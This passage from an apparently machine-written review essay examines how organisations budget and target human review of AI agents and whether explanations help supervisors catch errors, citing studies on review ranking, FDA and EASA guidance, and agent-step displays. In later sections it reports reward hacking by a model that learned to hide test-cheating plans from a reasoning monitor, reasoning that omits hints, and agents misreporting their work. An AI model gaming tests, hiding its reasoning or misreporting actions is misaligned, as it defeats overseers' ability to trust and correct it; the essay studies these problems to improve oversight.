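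The practice could therefore rate the task at the start and revise the rating as the agent learns more. *Can You Undo It?* tested a rule of this kind on recorded runs. Once the agent had read any data, it needed approval for every action that could send information outside, unless the destination was on an approved list. The paper could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The rule would have held that action for approval in all 29 cases, while a rule requiring approval before every change would have held it in 18. The 11 extra cases all depended on treating a visit to a web page, which looks like mere reading, as a possible way to leak data.

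This added few interruptions. Across 1,209 harmless runs, approval requests rose from 1,895 to 1,904. But these were replays of old runs, so nobody received the requests, and a person might have approved some of the harmful actions.

### Where a fixed amount of review should go

Even with perfect ratings, a supervisor may not have time to review every severe action. The obvious solution is to start with the riskiest, but some errors are much easier to correct than others. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking an AI model's answers by

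review value = chance of error × correctability × impact ÷ review cost.

Correctability is scored from 0 to 1 based on whether the evidence shows what is wrong and whether there is one clear way to fix it. The formula resembles the expected-loss test for whether a review is worthwhile, but it gives the benefit per unit of cost, so a supervisor can compare items.

Suppose a supervisor has time to check only one of two answers. One probably exaggerates a finding, for example by applying a result for older patients to everyone. The other may contain a wrong number, which the supervisor can check against a table. The chances of error below are invented, but the correctability and impact scores are those Park and colleagues use for these types of error.

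| Answer | Chance of error | Correctability | Impact | Review value at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated finding | 0.9 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.162 |
| Wrong number | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.500 |

The exaggerated finding is more likely to be wrong, and an error there would matter more, so a ranking by risk puts it first. Ranking by review value instead puts the number first, because the supervisor can probably fix it. The finding would return to first place only if the number took more than about three times as long to check.

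Park and colleagues tested the formula on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and reviewers had capacity to check 20% of the 720. Almost all the answers selected for review were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk or by review value. But the reviewers corrected about 43 errors when they started with the riskiest answers, leaving 88.1% of errors uncorrected, and about 102 when they ranked by review value, leaving 71.6%.

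Ranking by review value can leave severe errors unreviewed if they are hard to correct. When Park and colleagues weighted errors by their impact, the share left unreviewed was 66.8% under this ranking, compared with 54.9% under the risk ranking. In one set of results, the review-value ranking selected 93% of the wrong numbers but none of the exaggerated findings, which the paper treats as having twice the impact.

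The experiment also simplified the review. Park and colleagues constructed the errors themselves, and a fixed rule, rather than a person, decided whether a selected error counted as corrected. All reviews required the same resources. The correctability scores were assumptions, and adding 0.2 to the two values behind each score removed the advantage, with 0.888 of errors left uncorrected.

Agents' actions also differ from answers in that a reviewer can often prevent the harm without knowing the right solution. A doctor may refuse a dose they recognise as dangerous before working out the correct one. The experiment did not count this as a success, so for actions that a supervisor can stop, the practice should use the detection rate instead of correctability.

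Ranking reviews by the loss they prevent per pound can still put an unacceptable risk second. Suppose a patient's notes are missing, so the doctor has only a 5% chance of recognising a wrong dose. A £20 review then prevents £50 of the £1,000 expected loss, or £2.50 for each pound spent. Reviewing the supplier payment at an 80% detection rate prevents £8 per pound and should come first. But the dose change can't go ahead unreviewed, because its expected loss is twenty times what the partners tolerate. The agent should wait until someone finds the notes. The ranking is useful for dividing review time among actions the practice could accept, but not for determining which actions are acceptable.

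### What review costs in practice

Few organisations publish what they spend on reviewing agents. McKinsey's 2026 guide *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70–75% of the variable costs of an agent that handles customer service for a bank. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, make up 20–25%. For opening bank accounts, McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10–20% of the agent's runs. These are a consultancy's estimates, and the shares of cost may change as banks use more tokens. CNA's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* reports that spending on tokens could reach 20% of banks' total labour costs.

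Checking work can take longer than the work itself. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) estimates that a trained person needs six to eight minutes to assess a five-minute conversation with a voice agent. If three people each assessed 100 conversations a week, they would need about 35 hours in total. This is an internal estimate for detailed quality scoring, and a supervisor who looked only for serious errors might be faster.

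In software development, people at large organisations already spent 10–15% of their working hours checking one another's work, according to a figure cited in *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should take over this job. Waiting for a person also slows work down. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic also reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more code changes. But more productive programmers may have been more likely to choose auto mode, and more changes don't necessarily mean better software.

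The gap between what automated checks flag and what people can review is largest at the AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of its internal agents' work each week. People review about 50 of these, selected with the help of further automated filtering and AI-written summaries. If each record took seven minutes, like the voice conversations, reviewing all 100,000 would require about 290 full-time staff. People see only about one flagged record in 2,000, so an action that the monitors wrongly rate as minor has almost no chance of reaching a person.

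None of these sources gives the cost per error caught, which an organisation needs to judge whether its reviews are worthwhile. The practice in the example can calculate it from its invented figures. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the practice spends £2,500 for each wrong payment they stop, compared with an average loss of £20,000, and £12,500 for each wrong dose, compared with an average loss of £500,000.

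## How explainability limits what oversight can achieve

A doctor who reviews a dose change can prevent harm only if they can tell a wrong dose from a right one. Otherwise, they could refuse changes at random, but to stop 95% of the wrong ones, they would also have to refuse 95% of the right ones.

Gaube and colleagues point out that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when they should. Supervisors can therefore oversee individual actions only as far as they understand them. Without that understanding, a supervisor can still approve or refuse each action, but cannot base the decision on whether the action is right. The organisation then has to rely on general oversight, which doesn't require anyone to understand the individual case.

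The argument does not specify what the supervisor has to understand. It could be how the model works, or only whether a particular dose suits a particular patient.

### What each level of explanation allows

Suppose the agent proposes to halve a patient's dose because her kidneys are working less well. If the doctor sees only the result, 5 mg instead of 10 mg, they have to work out the dose themselves or guess. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the similar example of an AI that reports that a maze has a way through but doesn't show the path. A person can solve the maze, trust the AI blindly or ignore it. Solving the maze checks the AI's answer, but it repeats the work that the AI was supposed to save.

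With an action log, the doctor can also see which steps the agent took. The log might show that the agent opened the right patient's record and read a kidney test from March, but never opened a newer one from June. Logs help people find omissions and forbidden steps and reconstruct incidents, but they don't show whether the agent interpreted the March test correctly.

An agent's stated reasoning gives a doctor specific claims to check. If the agent writes that it is lowering a dose because of liver disease, and the patient has none, the doctor can refuse the change. But the stated reasoning may not match what caused the action, and a fluent argument for a wrong dose can be as convincing as one for the right dose.

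Linking each claim to its evidence makes checking much faster. The agent might link the kidney result to the laboratory report and the lower dose to a page of the prescribing guideline, so the doctor can open both and see whether they support the change. But the doctor sees only the evidence the agent cited. If a hospital specialist wrote last week that the patient must stay on 10 mg, every link could be correct and the dose still wrong. The log would help, because it shows whether the agent opened the specialist's letter.

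Researchers can get a deeper explanation by studying the model's internal workings. They change the part of the model they think is responsible for an output and check whether the output changes as they predicted. They might discover that the model gives too little weight to kidney tests in older patients, and the developer could then correct this before it harms anyone else. The doctor would learn which patients need extra care, but would still have to check whether this patient's dose is right.

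A doctor can sometimes check a result without trusting the agent. If a published formula gives the dose from the patient's weight and kidney function, the doctor can take both numbers from the original records and recalculate the dose. The doctor then doesn't need to know how the agent arrived at it. Many medical decisions have no such formula, though, and even when one exists, someone still has to know that it applies to this patient.

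### How explanations affect the remaining loss

The remaining-loss test shows how much these differences could matter. A dose change has an expected loss of £1,000 before review, and the partners tolerate £50 after it. The detection rates in the table are invented.

| What the doctor sees | Assumed detection rate | Remaining loss | Largest expected loss before review that would pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|
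| Bare result | 0.2 | £800 | £62.50 |
| Result and action log | 0.6 | £400 | £125 |
| Result and linked evidence | 0.96 | £40 | £1,250 |

The £20 review is worth its cost in all three cases, since it prevents £200 of expected loss even with a bare result. But only linked evidence makes the dose change acceptable. The last column comes from rearranging the test p·L·(1−d) ≤ T:

p·L ≤ T/(1−d).

When explanations are worse, a supervisor can safely approve only less severe actions. If the office manager had the same detection rates for payments, which have an expected loss of £100, the manager could safely approve a payment when shown a log, but not when shown only the result.

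Even with linked evidence, the doctor passes the test only narrowly. At a detection rate of 0.96, the doctor misses one wrong dose in 25, and the limit is one in 20. If more than one wrong dose in 20 comes from something the agent left out, a doctor who checks only the cited evidence will fail the test, however carefully they read.

### Interpretable models or proven accuracy

One way to avoid misleading explanations is to use only models that people can follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for this in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, that people can understand. Rudin contrasts such models with the common practice of building a second model to explain a "black box", a model that is too complicated or too secret to understand.

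Rudin mainly objects that the explanatory model can't be completely faithful to the original, because if it were, nobody would need the original. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are. Two models can also give the same answers for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

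Even an accurate explanation can leave out too much. Rudin shows maps of the parts of a photograph that an image model relied on. The map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute", so the maps don't show why the model chose one label over the other.

An interpretable model also makes it easier for supervisors to add information it lacks. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for this themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know COMPAS leaves it out. A doctor who could see that a dosing rule ignores pregnancy would know when to overrule it.

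Rudin rejects the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data with clearly meaningful features, such as age or test results. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions much more. Rudin also reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

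This evidence doesn't carry over easily to an agent that reads letters, writes messages and chooses its own tools, because nobody has a short list of rules that can do all of that. But the practice could have the agent collect the patient's weight and test results, and use a visible set of rules, rather than the agent, to calculate the dose. The agent could still copy a number wrongly, but the doctor would only have to check a few numbers against the original records.

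In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London disagrees with Rudin, arguing that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, explaining a result can matter less than verifying that the method is accurate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it did. Preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one could therefore harm patients. The disagreement with Rudin is partly about facts, since London's argument gives no reason to choose a black box over an interpretable model that is just as accurate.

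Fok and Weld accept that people should sometimes defer to a proven system. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should accept the AI's answer, even if it later turns out to be wrong. But someone who always defers can't catch any of the AI's errors. Proven accuracy is therefore a reason to let an agent act without a review of each decision, but it doesn't help anyone review those decisions.

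It is also harder to prove that an agent is accurate than that aspirin works, because aspirin stays the same from year to year, while an update to the model can make the agent's track record out of date.

### Checking the answer instead of the model

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a single decision only if it helps the person verify the answer. If an AI draws its path through a maze, for example, a person can quickly check whether the line crosses a wall. The person then has to solve only the mazes that the AI got wrong, so the two together can do better than either alone. With explanations, they clearly did so in only five of the 29 experimental comparisons that Fok and Weld collected, and all five allowed this kind of checking.

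An AI that is usually wrong can still improve people's decisions if they can recognise its errors. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies only 10% of images correctly but gives explanations that let people recognise every wrong answer. Someone who classifies 80% correctly alone would reach 82% with its help (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). They would still get some images wrong after rejecting the AI's answer, but a doctor who could recognise every wrong dose would prevent the harm just by refusing it.

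Whether an explanation lets a reader check an AI's answer depends on the question. If the AI highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm, the reader can accept the answer. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader can't tell whether the rest of the review is negative. Similarly, a doctor can confirm a patient's kidney function from a laboratory report, but needs more than one encouraging line in the notes to confirm that a treatment is working.

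Some explanations let a person check only part of an answer. Suppose an AI has to find the nearest of three exits from a maze. Fok and Weld expect that showing a path to one exit would help little, because it doesn't show that the others are further away. They expect that the shortest paths to all three would show which exit is nearest. An agent that proposes 5 mg could similarly present the evidence for staying at 10 mg and for stopping the drug. This would also make the specialist's letter harder to overlook.

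An agent can also give a bad explanation for a right answer. If it cites the wrong test for a correct dose, the doctor may reject the dose or have to work it out from scratch. Some outcomes are too uncertain for anyone to verify in advance. A doctor can confirm that a dose follows the guideline, but not that the patient will do well on it.

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. Suppose the agent copies a dose from a similar patient's record, then justifies it with a correct calculation that it never used. The doctor can check the calculation and safely approve the dose. But sooner or later the agent will copy a dose that doesn't suit the patient, so whoever monitors the whole deployment needs to know how it really chooses doses. Rudin's demand for faithful models matters most for this monitoring.

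### The FDA's test for clinical software

US law makes a similar distinction. If software that advises clinicians meets four criteria, it doesn't count as a medical device, and the rules for devices don't apply. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance. One criterion is that the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they rely primarily on their own judgment.

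To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language who the software is for, what information it uses, and how they developed and tested it. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data. This advice applies however complex the software is, and even if it is proprietary, so the FDA, unlike Rudin, doesn't insist on interpretable models.

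The FDA's examples show how much detail it expects. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure can qualify if the doctor can see which guideline it follows, how the patient's data match the criteria and what is missing. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but it fails because the doctor can't see which parts of the record it used, whether the training cases resemble their own patients or what most influenced the recommendation. A program that ranks treatments for depression also fails, because it doesn't provide the full studies or identify the ones that best match the patient.

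Software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, also fails, because even a very good explanation doesn't help clinicians who have no time to read it. The FDA considers it unlikely that they would have time to review the basis for the recommendation, and notes that automation bias increases under time pressure.

Software that fails this criterion counts as a medical device, and the FDA can require clearance or approval before the developer sells it. If clinicians can't check each recommendation, the regulator can examine the product instead, which is closer to London's approach. The practice's agent would fall under the device rules however well it explained its decisions, because it changes doses on its own, and another criterion excludes software intended to replace or direct a clinician's judgment from the exemption.

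The main weakness of the FDA's test is that it concerns what developers provide, not how many errors clinicians catch. A doctor could have easy access to every study and never open any of them. The guidance mentions only that some developers may need to test usability.

### Explanations by level of autonomy in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) varies the explanation for users according to how people and AI share the work. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) sets out what explanation an end user, such as a pilot or air traffic controller, would need at each level.

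| Level | What the AI does | Explanation the end user needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the user without changing how they work, e.g. by improving a traffic display | No more than with existing systems |
| 1B | Helps with decisions, e.g. by suggesting a diversion route | Enough to use the advice in a decision |
| 2A | Carries out assigned tasks, e.g. configuring the aircraft for landing | Enough to cooperate, without overloading the user |
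| 2B | Works towards a shared goal, e.g. as a virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate what to do |
| 3A | Works independently, but the user can override it | Enough to override it when necessary |
| 3B | Works entirely alone | None, because there is no end user |

At level 3B, end users no longer need explanations, but engineers and accident investigators still do, because an error can bring down an aircraft and they have to find out why. EASA therefore separates "operational explainability", for end users, from explainability for development and for analysis after the flight. It wants the developer to provide a way to record enough data to reconstruct the order of the system's inputs and outputs before an accident.

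EASA considers an explanation relevant if it lets the user assess whether a decision or action is appropriate. This is close to Fok and Weld's view, although EASA also wants explanations to help users cooperate with the system. An explanation might cover the system's goal, its data sources, the factors it weighed, and any trade-off between cost and risk.

The timing of an explanation also matters. EASA wants the crew to know before a system lowers the landing gear, because lowering it changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, the crew may have no use for an explanation until afterwards, when it can help prevent future errors but comes too late to help them stop the action.

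EASA's guidance suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail, which fits poorly with matching oversight to severity. A pilot whose trust is misplaced needs the evidence most. The possible harm would be a better reason to vary the detail. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes its newer proposal as classifying AI systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion for how much assurance they need.

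The concept paper is early, non-binding guidance. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and in June 2026 it released a draft that extends the concept paper to level 3. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026) adds a principle for AI tools used by approved aviation organisations. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should have to qualify at a level that matches the risk. Under the FDA's criterion, too, a tool needs closer examination if no one can check its results.

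### How much software developers want to understand

Software developers may also demand more understanding when more is at stake. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed five practitioners who use AI to write code. One said that a short-lived prototype might not need line-by-line understanding, but that changing the structure of a database requires precise understanding of every statement. Another used "operational explainability" in a different sense from EASA's, to mean that people can use logs and diagrams to diagnose and reconstruct a system when they need to, without reading all its code.

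This supports matching explanations to severity, but the evidence is limited. Only one developer made the point about stakes, and the developer who described operational explainability is a co-author of the paper.

The interviews also show what can happen when developers don't keep up with the code an AI writes. One developer described code as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". In another developer's project, AI-generated changes accumulated for months without enough review, and the team had to discard and rebuild a substantial feature. A third estimated that reviewing the AI's work takes three to four times as long as generating it. People can't study everything an agent produces at that rate, so the practice would do best to require linked evidence for dose changes but only a log of the mail.

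### What to do when understanding falls short

If the doctor can't understand a dose change well enough to catch 95% of errors, the practice can restrict what the agent does. It could let the agent collect information while a doctor sets every dose, or limit the agent to less dangerous dose changes. If the doctor has only an action log and catches only 60% of errors, the average loss from a wrong dose would have to fall from £500,000 to £62,500. A commentary published by Mondaq argues that people can no longer follow the most advanced agents. It advises companies to use agents for complex, high-consequence work only if the business case is compelling and the team is very experienced.

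Making the results checkable is usually better where possible, because it keeps more of the agent's help. A separate program could take the kidney result directly from the laboratory and recalculate the dose. The agent could also list the documents it didn't open.

Some answers remain hard to check. If the agent reports a dangerous interaction between two drugs, the doctor can look it up in a minute. If it reports that a patient's eight drugs have no dangerous interactions, the doctor would have to check 28 pairs. A program can check them easily, but it can find only the interactions in its database.

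When nobody can check an action in time, or at all, the organisation has to rely on testing and general oversight. This is how operators manage the braking of driverless cars. For the practice's dose changes, better explanations would also reduce the testing needed. Without review, the agent must get no more than 0.01% of doses wrong, which takes 30,000 error-free changes to show. If a doctor with an action log catches 60% of errors, the acceptable rate rises to 0.025% and the practice needs 12,000 changes. If the doctor has linked evidence and catches 96%, the acceptable rate is 0.25% and the practice needs 1,200, which would take just over a year. These numbers assume that somebody eventually discovers every error, including those the doctor missed.

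Testing can't replace individual review where people have a right to it, as rejected loan applicants in the EU may. If nobody can find out why the agent refused a loan, the reviewer can still read the file and make a new decision. This takes as long as deciding without the agent, but it is practical for a bank if few applicants contest a refusal.

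## Whether explanations help people find errors

In the invented figures for the practice, linked evidence raised the share of errors a doctor caught from 20% to 96%, which made an unacceptable dose change acceptable. Most experiments have found much smaller benefits from explanations, and in some, people became more willing to accept the AI's mistakes.

### How much explanations add to AI advice

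Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies that measured how often people classified cases correctly. An AI predicted the answer, and the explanations showed which facts about the case influenced the prediction, what would have to change for the prediction to change, or similar examples.

Among about 4,589 participants, those given a prediction with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than those with no help. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with this help would do better than about 70% of people without it.

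This comparison doesn't show what the explanations contributed, because the predictions alone could have produced the whole gain. Suppose someone gets 70% of cases right and the AI gets 85% right. That person would improve by 15 percentage points by copying every prediction, without reading an explanation or catching any of the AI's errors. A supervisor always sees the AI's output, so the relevant comparison for oversight is between people who see the output with an explanation and people who see it without one.

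Haag compared people who saw a prediction with an explanation to people who saw only the prediction, across studies with 7,706 participants in total. Explanations improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations, which means the average person with an explanation would do better than about 54% of people without one. Even this may be too high, because the benefit was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall benefit was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The form of the explanation made no clear difference.

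Accuracy can also stay the same while people catch fewer errors. In the following invented example, an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 of 100 | 50% |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 of 100 | 20% |

A study that measured only correct decisions would report that the explanations had no effect. But if doctors caught only 20% of wrong doses instead of 50%, the remaining loss per dose change would rise from £500 to £800. Haag's averages can't show whether anything like this happened, so they provide little evidence of how well explanations work as a safeguard.

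### Written explanations in an innovation contest

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring whether explanations help people find errors. It reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs contests for social ventures. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 entries to a health contest should go to the next round. Some decided without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some also saw its written reasons.

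Screeners who had AI help, with or without written reasons, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those who had none. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, meaning facts that a screener could check, adding reasons did not significantly change how often screeners followed the recommendation. When the grounds were subjective, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as other screeners.

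Following the AI more often is harmful only if its advice is wrong, so the researchers also compared the decisions with those of an expert panel. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the paper, analysed 3,002 decisions and concluded that screening with either kind of AI help was better than human-only screening. But a 2026 version found that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions, according to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026). The written reasons suppressed "productive overrides", in which a screener correctly rejects the AI's advice.

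The two versions differ on whether people given written reasons did better than people with no AI, but both found that the reasons did not improve on the recommendation alone. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that the panel had four experts. Screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time with or without its reasons, and 54% of the time when they had not seen its advice. The reasons therefore seem to have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many. Screeners let through fewer weak entries but rejected more that the panel wanted to keep. Neither Wright nor Okoone reports how many correct overrides were lost, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was.

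The consequences of such a shift depend on the task. If the practice's agent shortlists receptionists and gives fluent reasons for rejecting a good applicant, the partners will probably never discover the mistake. If it gives fluent reasons for holding back a payment, the office manager phones the supplier and the payment goes out a day late. The researchers suggest that written reasons could help in fraud detection, where an organisation may prefer people to be cautious.

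The experiment is a limited test of oversight because the panel's view of a promising innovation is an opinion, whereas a laboratory report can show that a dose is wrong. It also used GPT-4, which is an old model. But the screeners were working on a real contest, which is unusual in this research.

One possible reason for the result is that people read the explanation instead of checking the case. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they decided whether to accept an AI's changes to a shift plan. When explanations were on the screen, people's attention shifted from the plan to them. Several participants said the explanations made them trust the advice more, but they did not accept significantly more of it or feel more confident in their decisions.

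Not everyone reads this way. In the contest, screeners who clicked more when GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially if they could see its reasons. An explanation may give a sceptical reader something to investigate, but these screeners may also have already disagreed and been looking for support.

### Displays of an agent's steps

An agent may take dozens of steps, so its supervisor has to read far more than a recommendation and a paragraph of reasons. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each step, summaries and screenshots. The researchers' new display made people faster but no more accurate.

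In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and could step in at any time. The final result was still wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes and ten of twelve attempts to compare ticket prices for an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

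In the failed pizza order, the agent's list of steps showed three items added to the basket, but the basket contained two. The participant read the list and believed it. An agent's own list of its steps is therefore weaker evidence than a record from the system it acts on. The practice's office manager should check payments against the bank's records, not against the agent's description of what it paid.

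The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task.

| Display | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The list showed whether the agent had met each requirement of the task and what the agent had assumed, for example that a family buying museum membership would bring no guests. The list did best of the displays, but each display was tested on a different set of three tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

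Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and carry out one step badly. It might open the right patient's notes, find the right guideline and use the right formula, but enter a weight from three years ago. A flowchart of this work would look the same as one of a correct calculation.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record of steps and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged four answers with this new display and four with the ordinary one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one.

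The published figures imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so they found 54% of the errors both times. The whole gain in accuracy came from two right answers that participants had rejected with the old display. With the new display, their average confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. When they found an error, they took 3.8 minutes instead of 4.5.

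A detection rate of 54% would be just high enough for the practice's payments but far too low for its dose changes. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. People with less time or interest would probably repeat the task less often.

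The researchers also prepared the new display from the agent's own account, a mistake any organisation could make. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. In the practice, a tick beside "checked latest kidney test" would help a doctor only if it came from the record system and not from the agent.

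### Reports that link an agent's work to evidence

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, try to avoid this problem by building the report from the original records. A program that doesn't use an AI model extracts passages from an agent's log, notes where each came from, and groups them by what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded. An AI monitor then reads the result and points out decisions the user should verify.

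The researchers tested eight AI models as monitors, with and without this method. In one experiment, they changed five documented behaviours in each of 100 software projects, in ways that the existing tests didn't detect. One change makes a program count an answer as correct when it only resembles the right one. These errors are similar to the hidden defects that programmers often missed in *Looks Fine to Me*.

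Linking the evidence made the changes easier to locate but not always easier to understand. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for finding the changed code rose from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1, while its score for understanding the change stayed at 0.60. Similarly, a link could help a doctor find the right kidney test faster, but the doctor would still have to know what the result means for the dose.

Another test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitors saw only what came before the objection. At best, they pointed to relevant evidence in 55% of sessions without the method and 61% with it. Without the method, the average for three of the models fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The method raised the average for the longest third by 11 percentage points. This gain is useful, but monitors still missed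 the evidence in many long sessions, where a supervisor would most need help.

Sun and colleagues also added the method to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and describe five research tasks. In one, the agent's checks of an outside service passed because it reused a stored response and never contacted the service. Codex disclosed the problem only when it had the added review. Five examples show that such a report can reveal a hidden problem, but not how often it would. The main experiments tested AI monitors, so they don't show whether people would read the evidence and reach the right conclusion.

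### Whether stated reasoning can be trusted

An agent's stated reasoning is the easiest explanation to provide, because many models write it anyway. There is evidence against relying on it to help a supervisor recognise a wrong answer or discover that the agent did something it shouldn't have.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) found in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that showing people a model's reasoning made them more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. But showing them arguments both for and against an answer helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. This supports having the practice's agent present the case for staying at 10 mg as well as its case for 5 mg.

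A model's reasoning can also omit what determined its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are well out of date, so the rates may differ for current models.

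Training can make a model's explanations less useful for finding errors. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model trained on programming tasks that sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often stated this plan openly in its reasoning, so a second model that read the reasoning could detect the cheating. When the researchers penalised the model for writing such plans, it eventually learned to hide them and continued to cheat.

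A supervisor who relied on the reasoning would have had no warning, because the reasoning would have seemed cleaner. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

A supplier could unintentionally produce a similar effect by training an agent on doctors' decisions. If doctors send back dose changes when the agent's reasoning mentions a doubt, the agent may learn to leave out the doubt but still propose the doubtful dose. This makes Mitchell and colleagues' worry about agents adapting to careless approval more plausible, though the OpenAI experiment did not test it.

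An agent's stated reasoning is still worth reading because it can reveal problems. If the agent writes that it couldn't find a recent kidney test and used the one from March, the doctor knows what to check. But if the agent reports no problem, the doctor can't conclude that there was none. The practice could send more cases to a doctor when the agent reports a problem, but it should not skip a doctor's review because the agent reports none.

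Asking an agent to justify itself may not help people find errors. Some participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to question the agent in a chat, but MIT Sloan quotes Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, who describes systems like GPT-4 as "escalating persuasion when challenged". A doctor who doubts a dose would do better to ask the agent for the laboratory report than for more justification.

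### Explanations that persuade and explanations that allow a check

These results fit Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps only if it lets a person verify the answer. An explanation can be persuasive without pointing to facts that would expose a mistake. For example, an agent could write "The lower dose is safer given her declining kidney function" whether the dose was right or wrong. If it instead wrote "Kidney function was 38 on 12 June, and the guideline halves the dose below 45", a person could find an error in either claim by checking the laboratory report and the guideline.

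Common scores for explanations don't measure whether they help people find errors. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) note that language models can turn technical explanations into text that scores highly for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility. A well-written justification of a wrong dose could score highly on all three.

The best experimental support comes from Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers approved far fewer unsafe requests when they could compare the exact action with the user's instructions and the log. The innovation contest also fits, since written reasons made screeners defer more on matters of judgment but not on facts they could check. Haag found that the form of explanation made no clear difference, but this doesn't count against the distinction because the analysis grouped explanations by technique, not by whether people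 could verify the answer.

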